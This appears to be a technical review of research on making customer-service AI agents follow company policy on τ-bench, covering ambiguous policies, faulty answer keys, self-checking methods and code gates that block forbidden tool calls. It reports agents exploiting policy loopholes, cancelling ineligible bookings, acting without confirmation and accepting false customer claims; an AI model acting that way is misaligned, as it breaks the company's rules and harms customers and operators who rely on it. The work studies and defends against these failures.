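An agent may offer to cancel and rebook only if the cancellation meets one of the airline's four grounds, as it does in τ-bench's own example of the customer who wanted to fly to San Francisco. Otherwise the agent has cancelled a ticket without meeting the policy's conditions, even if it calls the result a new booking. This reading is open to some dispute, since Cao notes that the four grounds could apply only to refunds. GPT-5 adopted both readings in different runs of one task.

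When Anthropic reworded the policy to state explicitly that the airline wanted to prevent modifications by any route, the model stopped using the loopholes. The system card gives no figures, but it suggests that the unclear text was a large part of the problem. Companies that want to prevent an outcome should name it, because banning one method still allows others.

### Wrong answer keys

Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks and submitted the fixes to Sierra. Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 70% on the original tasks but 87.8% and 77.4% on the corrected ones, so the faulty tasks had hidden a gap of about ten points. Anthropic has an interest in corrections that favour its newest model. However, in the system card it recommends against using the original tasks to compare models or to measure how well a model follows a policy.

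Princeton reached a similar view of the airline tasks and dropped 24 of the 50 from its clean set. Some answer keys contained wrong values or passenger details. Some tasks were ambiguous or asked for changes to flights whose dates had passed. Other keys contradicted the policy, for instance by requiring the agent to make a cancellation that the policy forbids or issue a certificate to a customer who doesn't meet its preconditions. An agent can pass a task with a key like that only by breaking the policy.

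Princeton also publishes results for all 50 tasks. The two pages each list 13 agents, and if these are the same agents, comparing the results gives a rough idea of how much the faulty tasks matter. The average failure rate is 56% on the full set and 38% on the clean one, a drop of about a third. The average share of tasks with a policy violation is 19% on the full set and 14% on the clean one, a drop of about a quarter.

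Amazon produced its own corrected set, *τ²-Bench Verified*. Sierra credits it as a main source of the fixes in the March 2026 release, along with requests from other users, including several from Anthropic. According to the announcement, the fixes resolve ambiguities and correct expected actions that were wrong.

Cao compared the files from before and after the release. Sierra had changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that the audit had linked to loopholes, but had left both policies unchanged. Most of the seven fixes change the customer's script. Rossi now asks for the upgrade and then the flight change. The customer with the family emergency now refuses to upgrade under any circumstances, and customers with delayed flights say they don't want to change or cancel.

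Cao objects that the revised tasks still give opposite answers to the same question about upgrades. This seems overstated, because a single rule can allow an upgrade for a customer who asks for one but not for one who refuses. Cao's broader objection is sound, because the revisions fix particular tasks but leave the policy as unclear as before, and a customer without a script can raise the same question.

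The audit instead proposes a one-sentence rule that the agent should not suggest an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for it. This would settle both tasks, but it would also favour customers who already know about this workaround, which an airline might not want.

### Customers who leave before the agent can act

The simulated customer also causes failures. For τ²-bench, pairs of annotators read 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. They counted a customer mistake as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

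| Company | Conversations | Any customer error | Critical customer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telephone company | 50 | 16% | 6% |

In one of the shop's conversations, the agent asks the customer to confirm that they have listed every item they want to modify, because it can make the change only once. The customer says yes and asks the agent to proceed, but includes the signal that ends the conversation in the same message. The agent never gets a turn to make the change, so the order stays the same and the run fails.

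This agent did what the policy requires and failed, while an agent that modified the order without asking would have passed. When a simulated customer leaves while confirming, the test therefore penalises agents that follow the confirmation rule and rewards those that ignore it. The same mistake can also help an agent, as it did for Mistral when Sophia Taylor left early.

More often, the customer leaves out part of the script. In one airline conversation, the customer should have asked for a human agent when an outbound flight was unavailable, but told the agent to look for other flights. The telephone company's customers made fewer mistakes, probably because they have tools of their own that limit what they can do.

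In the same tests, GPT-4.1 failed 44% of its airline runs and 26% of its shop runs. Critical errors by the simulated customer could account for up to 30% of the airline failures (13 / 44) and 46% of the shop failures (12 / 26), if every such error caused a failure. The shop figure is very uncertain because it rests on only six conversations. Newer models may play the customer better, but some simulated customers still leave early in OpenRouter's more recent airline runs.

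### Learning the intended rule from feedback

If the policy's text is wrong, an agent that follows it more carefully will only make the same mistake more reliably. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, therefore try to have the agent learn what the company meant. They separate the written policy from the intended policy, and define the gap between them as the set of cases where the two disagree:

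Gap = {(σ, a) : written(σ, a) ≠ intended(σ, a)}

- σ is the current state, including the database and the conversation so far.
- a is a tool call with its inputs.
- written and intended each return "permit" or "deny" for that call in that state.

An agent that breaks the written policy has made an execution error. An agent that follows the written policy and still does the wrong thing has run into the gap. Choi, Yoon and their co-workers at Google Cloud and the University of Wisconsin-Madison looked at tasks that four leading models consistently failed and identified three kinds of gap:

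- The scope of a rule is unclear. The airline's insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons, and the text doesn't settle whether these are examples or the complete list.
- An exception is missing. The shop allows exchanges only for a different version of a product, so a customer whose chair arrives broken can't exchange it for the same chair.
- Two conditions depend on each other when they shouldn't. The airline pays compensation for a delay only if the customer also wants to change or cancel the booking.

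PolicyBank closes these gaps through a cycle of tests before the agent starts work:

1. A language model turns the policy into short entries, each about one use of one tool. An entry states when it applies, what the agent must check, which conditions allow the action and what to do next.
2. The agent looks up the relevant entries while it talks to a simulated customer.
3. A developer marks the conversation as a pass or a fail and explains what the agent should have done.
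4. A second model reads the trace and the feedback, then adds an entry, revises one or leaves them all as they are.

Choi and colleagues wrote 30 new tasks to test whether the agent could apply a corrected rule to similar cases. With the original policy, an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro passed 1% of the new airline tasks. PolicyBank raised this to 74%, and a clarification written by a person raised it to 90%. On the shop tasks, the score rose from 31% to 83%.

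The result depended heavily on the developer's explanation. When the second model received only the pass or fail, the airline score was 31%, and no task passed in all four trials. A pass or fail is too little information to identify which clause is wrong.

### An agent that talks itself out of a rule

A system that can loosen a rule may go too far, as Choi and colleagues show with the entry for insured cancellations. At first, the agent accepted only health and weather reasons. After feedback on one task, the second model broadened the entry, and the agent then cancelled a later reservation that wasn't eligible. Further feedback narrowed the entry to cover unforeseen events but not a customer's voluntary change of plans.

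A developer noticed the mistake and corrected it. In a live service, the ineligible cancellation would have gone through. The second model's instructions also encourage leniency. One of their examples of a good entry is advice to lean towards allowing an action when the customer has some form of cover and gives any reasonable justification, which would leave an agent with almost no preconditions to check.

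A deeper problem is that Choi, Yoon and their co-workers take the intended policy from τ²-bench's answer keys, assuming that a key shows what the company really wants. Their 21 new airline tasks derive from seven original tasks. Sierra has since reversed the keys for three of the originals, including Ethan Martin's, and Cao finds that the keys for two more contradict the policy. The agent may therefore have learned to repeat the test designers' mistakes on up to 15 of the new tasks.

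Choi and colleagues treat the exchange of a broken chair for an identical one as an exception missing from the shop's policy, whereas Cao considers the policy clear on this point. Replacing a broken chair is sensible, and many shops would want to allow it, but only the company can make that decision. If an agent infers the exception from feedback, someone with that authority needs to approve the new rule.

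### Telling agent error from policy error

These cases suggest a test for any recorded breach, in five steps:

1. Check the conversation. If the simulated customer departed from the script in a way that mattered, or left before the agent could act, the run is no evidence about the agent.
2. List every reading that the policy's text supports, before looking at the answer key.
3. Compare the agent's action and the key's action with those readings, using the table below.
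4. Check that the agent had established the facts its own reading depends on, and had the customer's confirmation. If it hadn't, the agent is at fault under any reading.
5. If the policy seems to be at fault, rewrite the clause so that it has one meaning and run the task again several times. A breach that continues is the agent's error.

| Does the agent's action fit a reading? | Does the key's action fit a reading? | What is at fault |
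|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, but a different one | The policy |
| No | Yes | The agent |
| Yes | No | The answer key |
| No | No | The agent and the key |

If the breach disappears in the fifth step, the result is not conclusive, because a blunter rule also helps an agent that had overlooked the original one. A company can use the same test on real conversations, with the policy owner's decision in place of the key.

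By this test, the policy was at fault when GPT-5 upgraded a ticket so it could change the flights. The agent was at fault when Mistral sent Ethan Martin a $50 certificate, because he would get nothing under the strict reading of the policy and $150 under the lenient one.

The fourth step catches errors that the table misses. Mei Brown, a customer whose flight was delayed, falsely claimed to be a gold member, and Mistral issued compensation without verifying her membership. Her business-class ticket would have qualified her on one reading of the policy, but Mistral had relied on the false claim.

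Some failures on a task with an ambiguous policy are still the agent's fault. In the family emergency case, where GPT-5 and Kimi tried the debatable upgrade, Mistral concluded in one run that the reservation was ineligible for cancellation and then cancelled it anyway.

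## Making the agent itself follow the policy

A clearer policy helps only if the agent follows it. One way to improve compliance is to train the agent's model differently or change what the model reads before it acts. The main argument for working on the agent itself is that only its model has access to the whole conversation. A tool receives an order number and a payment method, but not what the customer said five messages earlier.

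In *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, Chen, Liu and Yu (2026) classed 61 of the shop's 114 tasks as conflict tasks, in which the customer's wishes, the records and the rules affect one another. In 17 of these, the customer has a fallback plan or sets a condition. In another 10, the customer changes the request when the agent asks for confirmation.

One customer wants to return items from two orders and have each refund sent to the other order's payment method. If the shop doesn't allow that, the customer will accept ordinary refunds. A check in the return tool can reject the swapped refunds, but the agent still has to remember the fallback.

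Fixed rules also break easily, because a programmer has to choose one reading of each clause and foresee every case. The airline's policy alone had 15 loopholes. The gate that accepts only the exact reply "CONFIRM" would reject "just cancel it", which any current model can interpret correctly. When Anthropic stated the purpose of the airline's ban on flight changes, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped working around it, without anyone writing code.

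Models don't reliably follow the policy, and better models alone haven't solved the problem. Claude Opus 5 broke a rule in more than a third of its otherwise successful runs as a patient advocate.

### Why agents skip steps

Nested conditions seem to cause more trouble than long lists of rules. Liu and colleagues wrote artificial policies that varied the two separately. With five types of task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 75% of the time when the rules were one level deep, 35% at two levels and 6% at three. With rules one level deep, raising the number of task types from three to twelve lowered its success rate only from 84% to 47%. Newer models can probably handle more levels. Still, the airline's cancellation rule is nested, because the reason for cancelling matters only if the ticket is insured and the passenger hasn't flown yet.

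Long conversations may also cause errors. Mishra and colleagues read GPT-4o's traces and attributed many errors to forgetting. The agent dealt with only part of the original request or overlooked a rule it had received at the start. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that errors become more frequent as the conversation grows and that agents act on outdated information. Both groups cite earlier research in which models made poor use of material in the middle of a long text. This explanation is plausible, but the longest conversations also tend to involve the most complicated requests, so length may not be the cause.

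An agent's own actions can also make its information outdated. In a trace from Mishra and colleagues, the agent checked an order's status and got the customer's confirmation to exchange an office chair and a pet bed. But before submitting the exchange, it submitted a return from the same order. This changed the order's status, and the exchange was rejected.

The evidence that agents are too eager to please is indirect. The bank's voice agents often skipped the card-freeze offer when a caller was impatient, and GPT-5.4 sometimes gave in to false claims, but an agent that had lost track of the rule could have done the same. The voice agents also turned away nearly every caller who pretended to be bank staff, which is evidence against a general eagerness to please.

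Training may contribute too, because rewarding a model only for the correct final database also rewards runs that reach it without the customer's confirmation. Liu and colleagues, for example, had the model Qwen3-32B attempt 500 practice tasks and trained it on the 282 runs that succeeded. If the agent skipped a lookup in one of those runs and succeeded by luck, the model was trained on that run too. They didn't test whether selecting runs by their steps would have produced a more careful agent.

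### Looking for the step that ruins a run

Cuadron and colleagues, who work at Amazon, asked whether all of an agent's actions contribute equally to failure. They define a decisive deviation as follows:

1. Take a successful run of a task as the reference.
2. Take another run of the same task and find the first action at which the two differ.
3. If the other run failed, count that action as a decisive deviation.
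4. Note whether it was a read action or a write action.

Under this definition, a step can be called "decisive" even if it didn't affect the result. Suppose the reference run opens the customer's profile and then the order, while the failed run opens the order first and cancels the wrong item twenty steps later. The first difference is that two lookups were swapped, which is harmless. To show that a step decided the result, researchers would have to replace it and rerun the rest of the conversation, preferably many times.

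Their statistical test doesn't use the first deviation at all. It compares the number of actions in each run with the number in the successful reference:

d_write = |W(run) − W(reference)|

d_read = |R(run) − R(reference)|

log(odds of success) = b₀ + b₁ × d_write + b₂ × d_read

- W and R are the numbers of write and read actions in a run.
- The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure.
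- b₁ and b₂ measure how strongly each kind of difference goes together with failure, holding the other constant.

The table gives the reduction in the odds of success for each additional difference.

| Agent | Airline, write actions | Airline, read actions | Shop, write actions | Shop, read actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

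(The paper's abstract has the two companies the wrong way round, with 92% as the maximum for the airline and 96% for the shop.)

A percentage cut in the odds of success lowers the success rate by a smaller percentage. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time has odds of 60/40 = 1.5. Cutting those odds by 96% leaves 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06, a success rate of about 6% (0.06 / 1.06). Cutting them by 19% leaves 1.5 × 0.81 = 1.215, a success rate of about 55% (1.215 / 2.215).

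### What the regression says about cause

Much of the gap between read and write actions arises because runs are graded on the final state of the database, which only write actions change. A run with one extra cancellation will almost always end in the wrong state. The regression therefore mostly confirms that incorrect write actions leave errors in the database.

The regression can't show why the agent made the wrong change. If an agent cancels an ineligible ticket without ever opening the reservation, the mistake began with the missing lookup, but the regression links the failure mainly to the extra cancellation. Part of the association may also come from task difficulty, since harder tasks may involve both more write actions and more failures.

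The test only counts actions, so it also misses some errors. An agent has a write difference of zero if it cancels the wrong reservation instead of the right one, or if it cancels the right one without asking. The results therefore don't measure how often agents act without confirmation or before preconditions are resolved.

Write actions make up only 14% to 18% of all steps, so a company that can closely check only some steps should check those. This conclusion hardly depends on the regression.

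### Stopping before each write action

SABER, the safeguard that Cuadron and colleagues built on this finding, adds an auxiliary model to the agent. The auxiliary can be a second copy of the agent's own model. It works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, and the auxiliary model determines whether it is a write action. Read actions go ahead.
2. For a write action, the auxiliary describes the call in plain language, with its main preconditions and effects, and asks the customer to confirm.
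3. To keep the rules fresh, the auxiliary inserts a short reminder of the policy and the tools' limits into the agent's reasoning. Cuadron and colleagues call this targeted reflection.
4. The agent reads the customer's answer and either makes the call or revises it.
5. As the conversation grows, the auxiliary summarises it in blocks and keeps the blocks most relevant to the customer's latest message.

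Cuadron and colleagues tested SABER on the original tasks and on τ-Bench Verified, their corrected version of those tasks. The figures are success rates without and with SABER, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% → 63.3% | 58.5% → 78.2% | 64.3% → 71.6% | 66.9% → 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% → 62.6% | 78.9% → 82.0% | 77.1% → 76.5% | 81.4% → 83.0% |
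| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% → 56.0% | 72.1% → 80.3% | 73.3% → 78.3% | 82.3% → 81.0% |

Qwen, the weakest of the three agents on the corrected tasks, gained the most on them. GPT-5 gained 17 points on the original airline tasks but only three on the corrected ones, and the two stronger agents hardly improved on the corrected shop tasks. On the corrected airline tasks, the reminder and the confirmation request each raised Qwen's score by about ten points, and together they raised it by about twenty. On the shop tasks, either one alone did better than both together (about 81% versus 78%).

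All of these figures measure task success. SABER asks for confirmation by design, so missing confirmations should have become rarer, but Cuadron and colleagues didn't count them. To prevent endless rounds of questions, SABER doesn't check the agent's next action after the customer replies. If a customer says "no, use my other card", the revised call goes through at once, even if the agent has picked the wrong card or the total has changed.

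They also did not count unresolved preconditions, and on at least one task a higher score may mean a less careful agent. In that task, a customer claims that someone approved his cancellation by phone. The corrected answer key requires the agent to open the reservation and then cancel it based on that approval, although none of the airline's four grounds for cancellation mentions approval by phone.

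### Restating the request and the rules

Mishra and colleagues' method, published in August 2025, changes what the agent reads before it decides anything. Their system adds three things to the customer's latest message:

- all of the customer's earlier messages
- a checklist of the policy rules that apply, which a separate prompt to the model produces
- a short list of suitable tools, with a reason for each

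The agent's instructions also tell it to ask follow-up questions when information is missing and to call a tool only when it has valid data that satisfies every relevant rule.

With GPT-4o, this made the agent more consistent but hardly more successful on average. Its success rate fell from 60.5% to 58.3% on the shop tasks and rose from 42.4% to 45.2% or 47.2% on the airline tasks (the paper gives both figures). The chance of passing the same task five times in a row (pass^5) rose from 26% to 37% for the shop and from 20% to 30% for the airline. Adding only the earlier messages, only the checklist or only the tool list left the airline's pass^5 at 16% or lower, below the ordinary agent's 20%, so the parts seem to depend on each other.

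Mishra and colleagues also measured only task success. The checklist should help with unresolved preconditions because it shows the agent the relevant rules. However, the model that writes the checklist is prompted to return "None" when the customer is answering one of the agent's questions. A customer's "yes" to a proposed change is such an answer, so the agent gets no new checklist just before it makes the change.

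### Training the policy into the model

Liu and colleagues tried to teach the model the policy so that the company could leave the document out of the instructions. Their method, from October 2025, has four steps:

1. A language model splits the policy into separate rules and sorts them by type.
2. It writes training material for each type. Facts become paraphrases and questions with answers, and rules of conduct become model responses. For complex conditions, it invents many cases and works out the answers, such as how much a particular passenger owes for extra bags.
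3. The agent's model trains on this material and then on complete runs of tasks.
4. In use, a short identifier replaces the policy in the instructions.

On the artificial policies with the deepest rules, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 1% of the time with the policy in its instructions and 85% of the time after training with 30,000 example runs. The newer Qwen3-32B already succeeded 53% of the time with the policy in its instructions, and its success rate fell slightly to 47% after the same training.

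On τ-bench, Qwen3-32B succeeded on 26.96% of the tasks with the policy in its instructions and on 28.70% after the full training. Those percentages match 31 and 33 of the 115 retail tasks, so the improvement is apparently two tasks in a single run. The clearer benefit was that the input became about 35% shorter.

This experiment couldn't measure missing confirmations, because the agent received the complete request at the start and had no customer to ask. Liu and colleagues didn't count unresolved preconditions either.

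Training also makes a policy harder to change. When Liu and colleagues overrode some of the rules after training, the trained Qwen3-32B's success rate was 25%, compared with 53% for the untrained model with the policy in its instructions. When they replaced the whole policy, the trained model's success rate was 5%. An airline that shortened its 24-hour cancellation window could end up with an agent that still applied the old one.

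### Thinking harder about difficult requests

Extra checks cost time, and most requests are simple. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed using them only on difficult conversations:

1. After each customer message, the agent's model labels the conversation "simple" or "complex". For the shop, signs of complexity include several requests, fallback plans and actions that could block one another.
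2. A simple conversation continues as usual. Once the model has labelled a conversation complex, the agent uses a more careful procedure until the end.
3. Under that procedure, the agent can raise a conflict with the customer before acting. When it proposes a write action, the same model reconsiders the call, with more reasoning where the provider allows it.
4. The model then keeps the call, corrects it, asks the customer a question or drops it.

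When the agent reconsiders an action, it also checks whether the action could block a later request. An agent that had checked this before exchanging Yusuf Rossi's keyboard might have remembered the thermostat.

Chen and colleagues ran every task four times and counted it as passed if at least three runs succeeded. On the 50 airline tasks, Gemini 3.5 improved from 34 passes to 39 and GPT-5.5 from 37 to 42. On the shop tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 53 of the 61 conflict tasks, up from 48, but its total over all 114 tasks fell from 96 to 89.

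On the other 53 tasks, then, GPT-5.5 went from 48 passes to 36. This is odd, because Chen and colleagues report that only conflict tasks triggered the careful procedure in the shop. If so, the agent handled those 53 tasks in the usual way and still lost twelve of them. Either the new system had a side effect they didn't identify, or results vary so much between runs that a gain of five tasks means little. (Gemini 3.5 showed no such drop. Its shop total rose by seven tasks with one simulated customer and by four with another.)

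Some of the improvement comes from getting agents to act, rather than getting them to wait. In one airline task, the customer agrees to a new itinerary, but the ordinary agent keeps discussing the refund and never changes the booking. The new system nudges the agent to act once the customer has approved. The instructions for the reconsideration step also tell the model not to replace a valid write action with another request for confirmation. Both measures seem sensible, but they work against the caution needed to stop agents from acting without confirmation.

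The airline version also skips the extra reconsideration in some of the riskiest conversations. Its instructions classify requests as simple if the agent will probably refuse them, including cancellations outside the rules and changes to basic economy flights. If the agent wrongly grants one of these requests, the tool call runs without that extra check.

Like the other three studies, this one measured task success, and it treated additional confirmations mainly as a drawback. It could have measured their benefit using the 10 shop tasks in which the customer revises the request at confirmation. The ordinary Gemini agent passed only 4 of these, but Chen and colleagues don't report how the new system did on them.

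### When a model checks itself

An agent that misreads a clause is likely to misread it again when it checks its own work. For example, if it treats an upgraded ticket as no longer basic economy, it will approve the flight change that follows. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may favour its own output and miss an error because of the same blind spot that caused it.

A checker catches fewer errors when it shares the agent's misreadings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent proposes ten wrong write actions and a checker catches 80% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all ten, two get through. If five of them come from a misreading that the checker shares, it misses those five and one of the others, so six get through. Repeating the check with the same model would still leave at least five.

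The experiments offer some support for this but don't settle it. In SABER, Qwen3-Thinking's score on the corrected airline tasks rose by about ten points when it served as its own auxiliary, and by about twice as much when a sibling model, Qwen3-Instruct, filled that role. The sibling may have made different mistakes, or it may have been better at writing summaries and reminders.

Mishra and colleagues tested self-checking more directly. Before each tool call, GPT-4o retrieved the relevant rules and checked the call against them once. On the shop tasks, its success rate was 51.1%, compared with 60.5% for the ordinary agent, and its pass^5 was 18%, compared with 26%. On the airline tasks, the average success rate rose by about two points and pass^5 stayed at 20%. A bad check can evidently make an agent less successful, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may be better at checking.

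Self-checking is easy to set up because nobody has to translate the policy into code or maintain a separate checker. A model can also consider questions that no database can answer, such as whether the customer has mentioned every item. The method works almost anywhere, and SABER's reminder even raised Qwen3-Thinking's score on a programming test from 42.6% to 45.1%. But the checks take time. In eight shop tasks that improved under Chen and colleagues' system, the average conversation grew from 36 to 74 seconds, though the customer sent less than one extra message on average.

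Self-checking also works well when the agent forgets a rule that it would apply correctly if reminded. In a shop with simple rules, most of the agent's errors may be of this kind. But if an airline's agent misunderstands the cancellation rule, the airline needs a check that doesn't depend on the agent's understanding of that rule.

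## Enforcing policy conditions in code outside the model

An airline can enforce its cancellation rule with a gate, which is code outside the model that looks up the booking itself and lets the cancellation call run only if the booking meets the conditions. Gates work best for conditions that can be checked against a record, such as the fare class, the booking time or a logged identity check.

Access to the whole conversation doesn't help the model check these preconditions, because nothing a customer says can change facts such as the cabin class of their ticket. It may even do harm, since the conversation can contain false claims and sad stories. A gate that reads the booking time from the reservation returns the same result regardless of how long the conversation has run or how hard the customer pleads.

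Companies already use software to enforce policy conditions on human staff. If a clerk's booking software won't refund a non-refundable fare, no customer can talk the clerk into refunding it. It would be odd to give a language model discretion that experienced employees don't have. A model that follows a rule 99% of the time would grant about 10 of every 1,000 forbidden requests, while correct code would grant none. A check in code also takes microseconds, can be read by an auditor, and keeps working when the company switches to another model.

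### A cancellation rule as code

Rabinovich and colleagues sketch the code for the airline's 24-hour rule. The pseudocode below extends their sketch to the whole cancellation rule:

```
check_cancellation(reservation_id):
    r = look_up_reservation(reservation_id)
    if any flight in r has been flown:   BLOCK "transfer to a human"
    if now - r.booked_at < 24 hours:     ALLOW
    if the airline cancelled a flight:   ALLOW
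    if r.cabin is "business":            ALLOW
    if r has insurance:                  ASK "reason for cancelling?"
    BLOCK "no ground for cancelling applies"
```

Suppose it is 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and two customers want to cancel uninsured economy tickets. One booked at 3 p.m. on Monday and the other at 9 p.m. on Sunday.

| Check | Booked Monday, 3 p.m. | Booked Sunday, 9 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Any flight flown? | No | No |
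| Less than 24 hours since booking? | Yes (18 hours) | No (36 hours) |
| Flight cancelled by the airline? | Not checked | No |
| Business class? | Not checked | No |
| Insurance? | Not checked | No |
| Result | ALLOW | BLOCK |

If the second customer claims to have booked this morning, the result is the same, because the code never reads the customer's messages. The gate also looks up the reservation itself, so the agent can no longer cause a forbidden cancellation by skipping that check.

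If the second ticket were insured, the code would return ASK, because only the customer can supply the reason for cancelling. The policy doesn't specify whether a booking made exactly 24 hours ago counts. The code uses "<" rather than "≤", so it excludes such a booking.

### How ToolGuard writes the code

Writing such checks by hand takes time, and someone has to update them whenever the policy changes. ToolGuard, whose code Rabinovich and colleagues reused to detect near misses, automates most of the work. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM Research describe how it works:

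1. A language model reads the policy and the tool descriptions, and links each rule to the tools it restricts. It quotes the relevant sentences so that a person can check them.
2. For each rule, the model writes example requests that comply with it and others that violate it.
3. A model turns the examples into tests and writes the guard code, with a separate function for each rule. It revises the code until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.
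4. When the agent proposes a write action, the guard for that tool runs first. It can read the inputs of the call and look up records. If a rule fails, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives an explanation and can revise its plan.

The weak point is translating the written policy into code. GPT-4o, the best model at linking rules to tools, found 77% of the relevant passages in the airline's policy. A rule that the model misses gets no guard, and Zwerdling and colleagues point out that a human reviewer can more easily delete an unnecessary rule than notice a missing one. When they lengthened the policy by appending another company's retail rules, GPT-4o's combined score for precision and recall fell from 0.80 to 0.65.

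Zwerdling and colleagues also wrote 61 tests by hand to check the guards. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed 82% of these on average when people had linked the rules to the tools, and 75% when a model had. The lowest pass rate for any one tool was 54%. The guards failed more often on requests they should have allowed than on requests they should have blocked, because invented code kept them from running to the end. Newer models would probably write better code, but a company should still have someone review it.

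Even so, the automatically written guards helped when Zwerdling and colleagues tested them on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, with ten attempts at each. The average success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks that passed all ten times from 5 to 11. Giving the agent the policy again before each action and asking it to reconsider raised that number only to 6. This is fairly direct evidence that code can enforce such rules better than a model checking itself.

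The study doesn't report results for the other 28 airline tasks, where a faulty guard could block a legitimate request. This omission is serious because the guards failed mostly on permitted requests. A guard also can't correct an agent that wrongly refuses a request, because the guard runs only when the agent proposes an action.

Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, offers ToolGuard as a trial feature, described on its *Policies (Beta)* page. Developers write the rules in plain language, and the feature generates the guard code and stores it for reuse.

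### Keeping a record of established facts

ToolGuard's guards look up the facts themselves. LedgerAgent, by Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues (2026), instead keeps a ledger of what the agent has already looked up. The ledger is a structured list in which each record has a fixed address, such as `orders.1234`. Only successful read actions can add or update entries; the customer's claims, the agent's own statements and the results of write actions cannot.

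One program adds the ledger to the model's input at every turn, so that the model doesn't have to search through a long conversation for an order's status. Before each write action, another program checks the call against the ledger, then allows the call, blocks it, or returns it to the agent with the condition that failed. Uddin and colleagues wrote 28 such conditions by hand: 10 for the airline, 12 for the shop and 6 for the telephone company.

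The table gives average success rates without and with LedgerAgent.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Telephone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.0% → 74.0% | 57.5% → 70.6% | 90.8% → 76.5% |
| GLM-5 | 66.5% → 76.0% | 61.0% → 67.1% | 80.3% → 75.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 61.5% → 63.0% | 33.6% → 58.1% | 81.8% → 74.8% |

All three models did better for the airline and the shop but worse for the telephone company, possibly because its customers can change settings on their own phones, which makes the ledger outdated until the agent checks again.

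The gate can't account for all of the improvement, because success rates still rose by 7.5 to 10 points when Uddin and colleagues tested the ledger on 20 telehealth tasks without any gate conditions. Part of the benefit seems to come from giving the model a clear list of facts. The results are success rates rather than counts of violations, so they don't show how many forbidden actions the gate prevented.

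A ledger can also be out of date. After Yusuf Rossi's keyboard exchange, the ledger would still list his order as "delivered" until the agent looked the order up again. A gate that reads the database just before each call avoids this problem.

### Requiring verification at the bank

The cleanest test of a gate uses the simulated bank in τ³-Bench. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) created PreconditionGateAgent by adding one rule to an ordinary agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the agent makes a write call before it has successfully logged the customer's identity check, software intercepts the call and tells the agent to verify the customer first.

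They also tested a phase-based agent, whose code moves each conversation through fixed stages: greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation. The agent can use only certain tools in each stage. The code is supposed to send the agent back to verification if it reaches execution without verifying the customer.

| Agent | Tasks with a write action before verification | Task success | Cost per task |
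|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.009 |
| With the gate | 0% | 0.490 | $0.022 |
| Phase-based | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.016 |

With the gate, none of the agent's 467 write calls ran before verification, compared with 1.4% of the ordinary agent's write calls. The 4.3% for the ordinary agent is a share of tasks. Any working gate would produce a zero here, so the more informative result is that task success didn't fall. It rose from 0.462 to 0.490, which is within the normal variation between runs.

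The phase-based agent failed on both counts because its code controlled the stage of the conversation rather than the write action itself. The code had to infer the stage and sometimes got it wrong. If it put an unverified customer's conversation in the wrong stage, a write call could run without the check. A wrong stage could also leave the agent without a tool it needed. The phase-based agent repeated failing calls more often than the ordinary agent, and 53% of its write calls had correct inputs, compared with 72% of the ordinary agent's.

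A phase-based design works well for a form that everyone completes in the same order. But a bank customer may ask a question, report a stolen card and then return to the question. The gate only looks for the identity check in the log, so it doesn't have to track these changes of topic.

The test was fairly easy for the gate. Lim and colleagues ran each task once and gave the agent the bank documents it needed, so it didn't have to search for them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also rarely tried to act before verification. An ordinary agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 41.7% of tasks, but Lim and colleagues report no results for Haiku with the gate. Additional written instructions cut Haiku's rate to 15.6%, but its task success fell from 0.250 to 0.156. It is still unclear whether a gate would prevent this loss in agents that often try to act before verification.

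Lim and colleagues attribute the higher cost to longer conversations. This explanation seems incomplete, since the gate probably had to intervene only a few times, and that would hardly double the average cost.

How often a gate has to block an agent also depends on the customers. The ordinary Qwen3.5-Flash agent acted before verification in 32.0% of tasks when GPT-4o mini played the customer, but in 10.4% when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. A company therefore can't tell from a simulation alone how often a gate would block its agent when it serves real customers.

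### Authentication before authentication

The bank's rule was simple enough to write by hand. With a whole policy, some rules will go wrong in translation, and a gate enforces a wrong rule as strictly as a right one. *NOMOS* is useful here because its developers, at the company Corners, counted the faulty rules. Their system compiles a policy in four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
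2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It can choose only from conditions that people have defined in advance, such as "the cabin is basic economy". It repeats the whole process five times.
3. A program compares every candidate with the tool descriptions, and repairs or rejects those that can't work. Programmers call this static verification, because it examines the rules without running them.
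4. A program keeps the rules that most of the five rounds produced and merges the duplicates.

The system reduced 79 candidate rules from the airline's policy to 10, and 53 from the shop's to 5. Static verification found faults in 37% of the airline's candidates and 13% of the shop's. Some faulty candidates depended on an input that the tool doesn't take. Others required the customer's approval for a lookup, such as checking a flight.

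The worst fault came from the shop's requirement to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the two lookup tools it uses to do so. The agent could therefore never have helped anyone.

A program can find this deadlock by comparing two sets:

deadlock = [E is not empty] and [every tool in E is also in G]

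- G is the set of tools that the rule blocks until its condition is true.
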